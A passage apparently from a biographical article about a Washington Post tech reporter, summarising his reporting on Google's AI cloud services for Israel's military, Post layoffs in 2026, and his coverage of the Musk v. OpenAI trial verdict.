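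The documents came from Google's cloud division. In the weeks after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel's Defense Ministry urgently wanted to expand its use of Vertex, a Google service that lets customers apply AI to their own data. A Google employee pushed for the request internally and warned that the military would go to Amazon if Google didn't provide more access quickly. The warning was credible because Amazon was already working for the government under the same contract. In mid-November the employee thanked a colleague for helping with the ministry's request.

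More requests followed in the spring and summer of 2024, this time on behalf of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). In late November 2024 an employee asked for access to Gemini, Google's most advanced AI, because the IDF wanted to build its own assistant for processing documents and audio.

The Post reported that Google had fulfilled requests for more access. The most specific evidence it described is the note of thanks, which concerns the Defense Ministry's 2023 request. The article also describes a request for access to Gemini but doesn't say whether Google granted it. The Post said twice that the documents don't show what the military did with any of the technology. The military might have used the tools for office work far from the fighting.

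Two other pieces of evidence suggest use in combat, but neither is conclusive. Gaby Portnoy, head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, said at a conference in early 2024 that thanks to Nimbus "phenomenal things are happening during the fighting", and refused to elaborate. The IDF had also used an AI system called Habsora to propose thousands of targets in Gaza, but it had developed the system itself, and the Post couldn't establish whether Habsora used commercial cloud services. A senior IDF official described a non-combat use for generative AI, searching the military's own audio, video and text to audit its operations before the attack.

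Google, Amazon and the IDF all declined to comment. Google's earlier statement about Nimbus was narrow, so an assistant for sorting documents might not contradict it. The request for Gemini is harder to reconcile with the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, which Hassabis said in 2015 ruled out any military or surveillance use of DeepMind's technology. Gemini is now a product of the division he runs. In the summer of 2024, more than 100 Google employees asked managers and the human rights team to review the company's work with the Israeli military, and one of them told the Post that Google ignored the requests.

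The Post disclosed in the article that its owner, Jeff Bezos, had founded Amazon. This was a conflict of interest because the documents embarrassed Google, an Amazon competitor. But The Post also identified Amazon as Google's partner in Nimbus and as the company ready to take over the work.

### Colleagues, layoffs and his current post

De Vynck's confirmed co-authors at the Post include Tiku, Oremus and Cat Zakrzewski, who wrote with him about exposure apps in 2021. If De Vynck and Tiku also wrote the May 2023 story on Google's research together, he worked with Tiku more often than with either of the other two.

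The Post laid off many employees on 4 February 2026, though counts differ. *WAPO'S AXE FALLS ON 300 STAFF* (Wimple, 2026), a New York Times article that the Bangkok Post reprinted, included Martin Weil among the veterans who lost their jobs. Weil had been listening to the police scanner on the night of the Watergate burglary in 1972.

De Vynck was still at the paper more than three months later, covering the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had followed the dispute since at least autumn 2024, when he reported that Musk was extending the suit to Microsoft. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and accused it of betraying its charitable mission by adding a profit-making arm. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had known of and supported the plan, and had sued only when the company became a serious competitor to his own. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) records that the nine jurors in Oakland, California,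 reached their verdict within two hours on 18 May. They found that Musk had sued too late, which left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal.

That day the presenter Geoff Bennett interviewed De Vynck about the verdict and introduced him as "a tech reporter for The Washington Post", according to the transcript of PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. This is the latest dated evidence of his job. HumanX's page for the March 2027 conference gives the same title, but it repeats a biography HumanX was already using in 2025.
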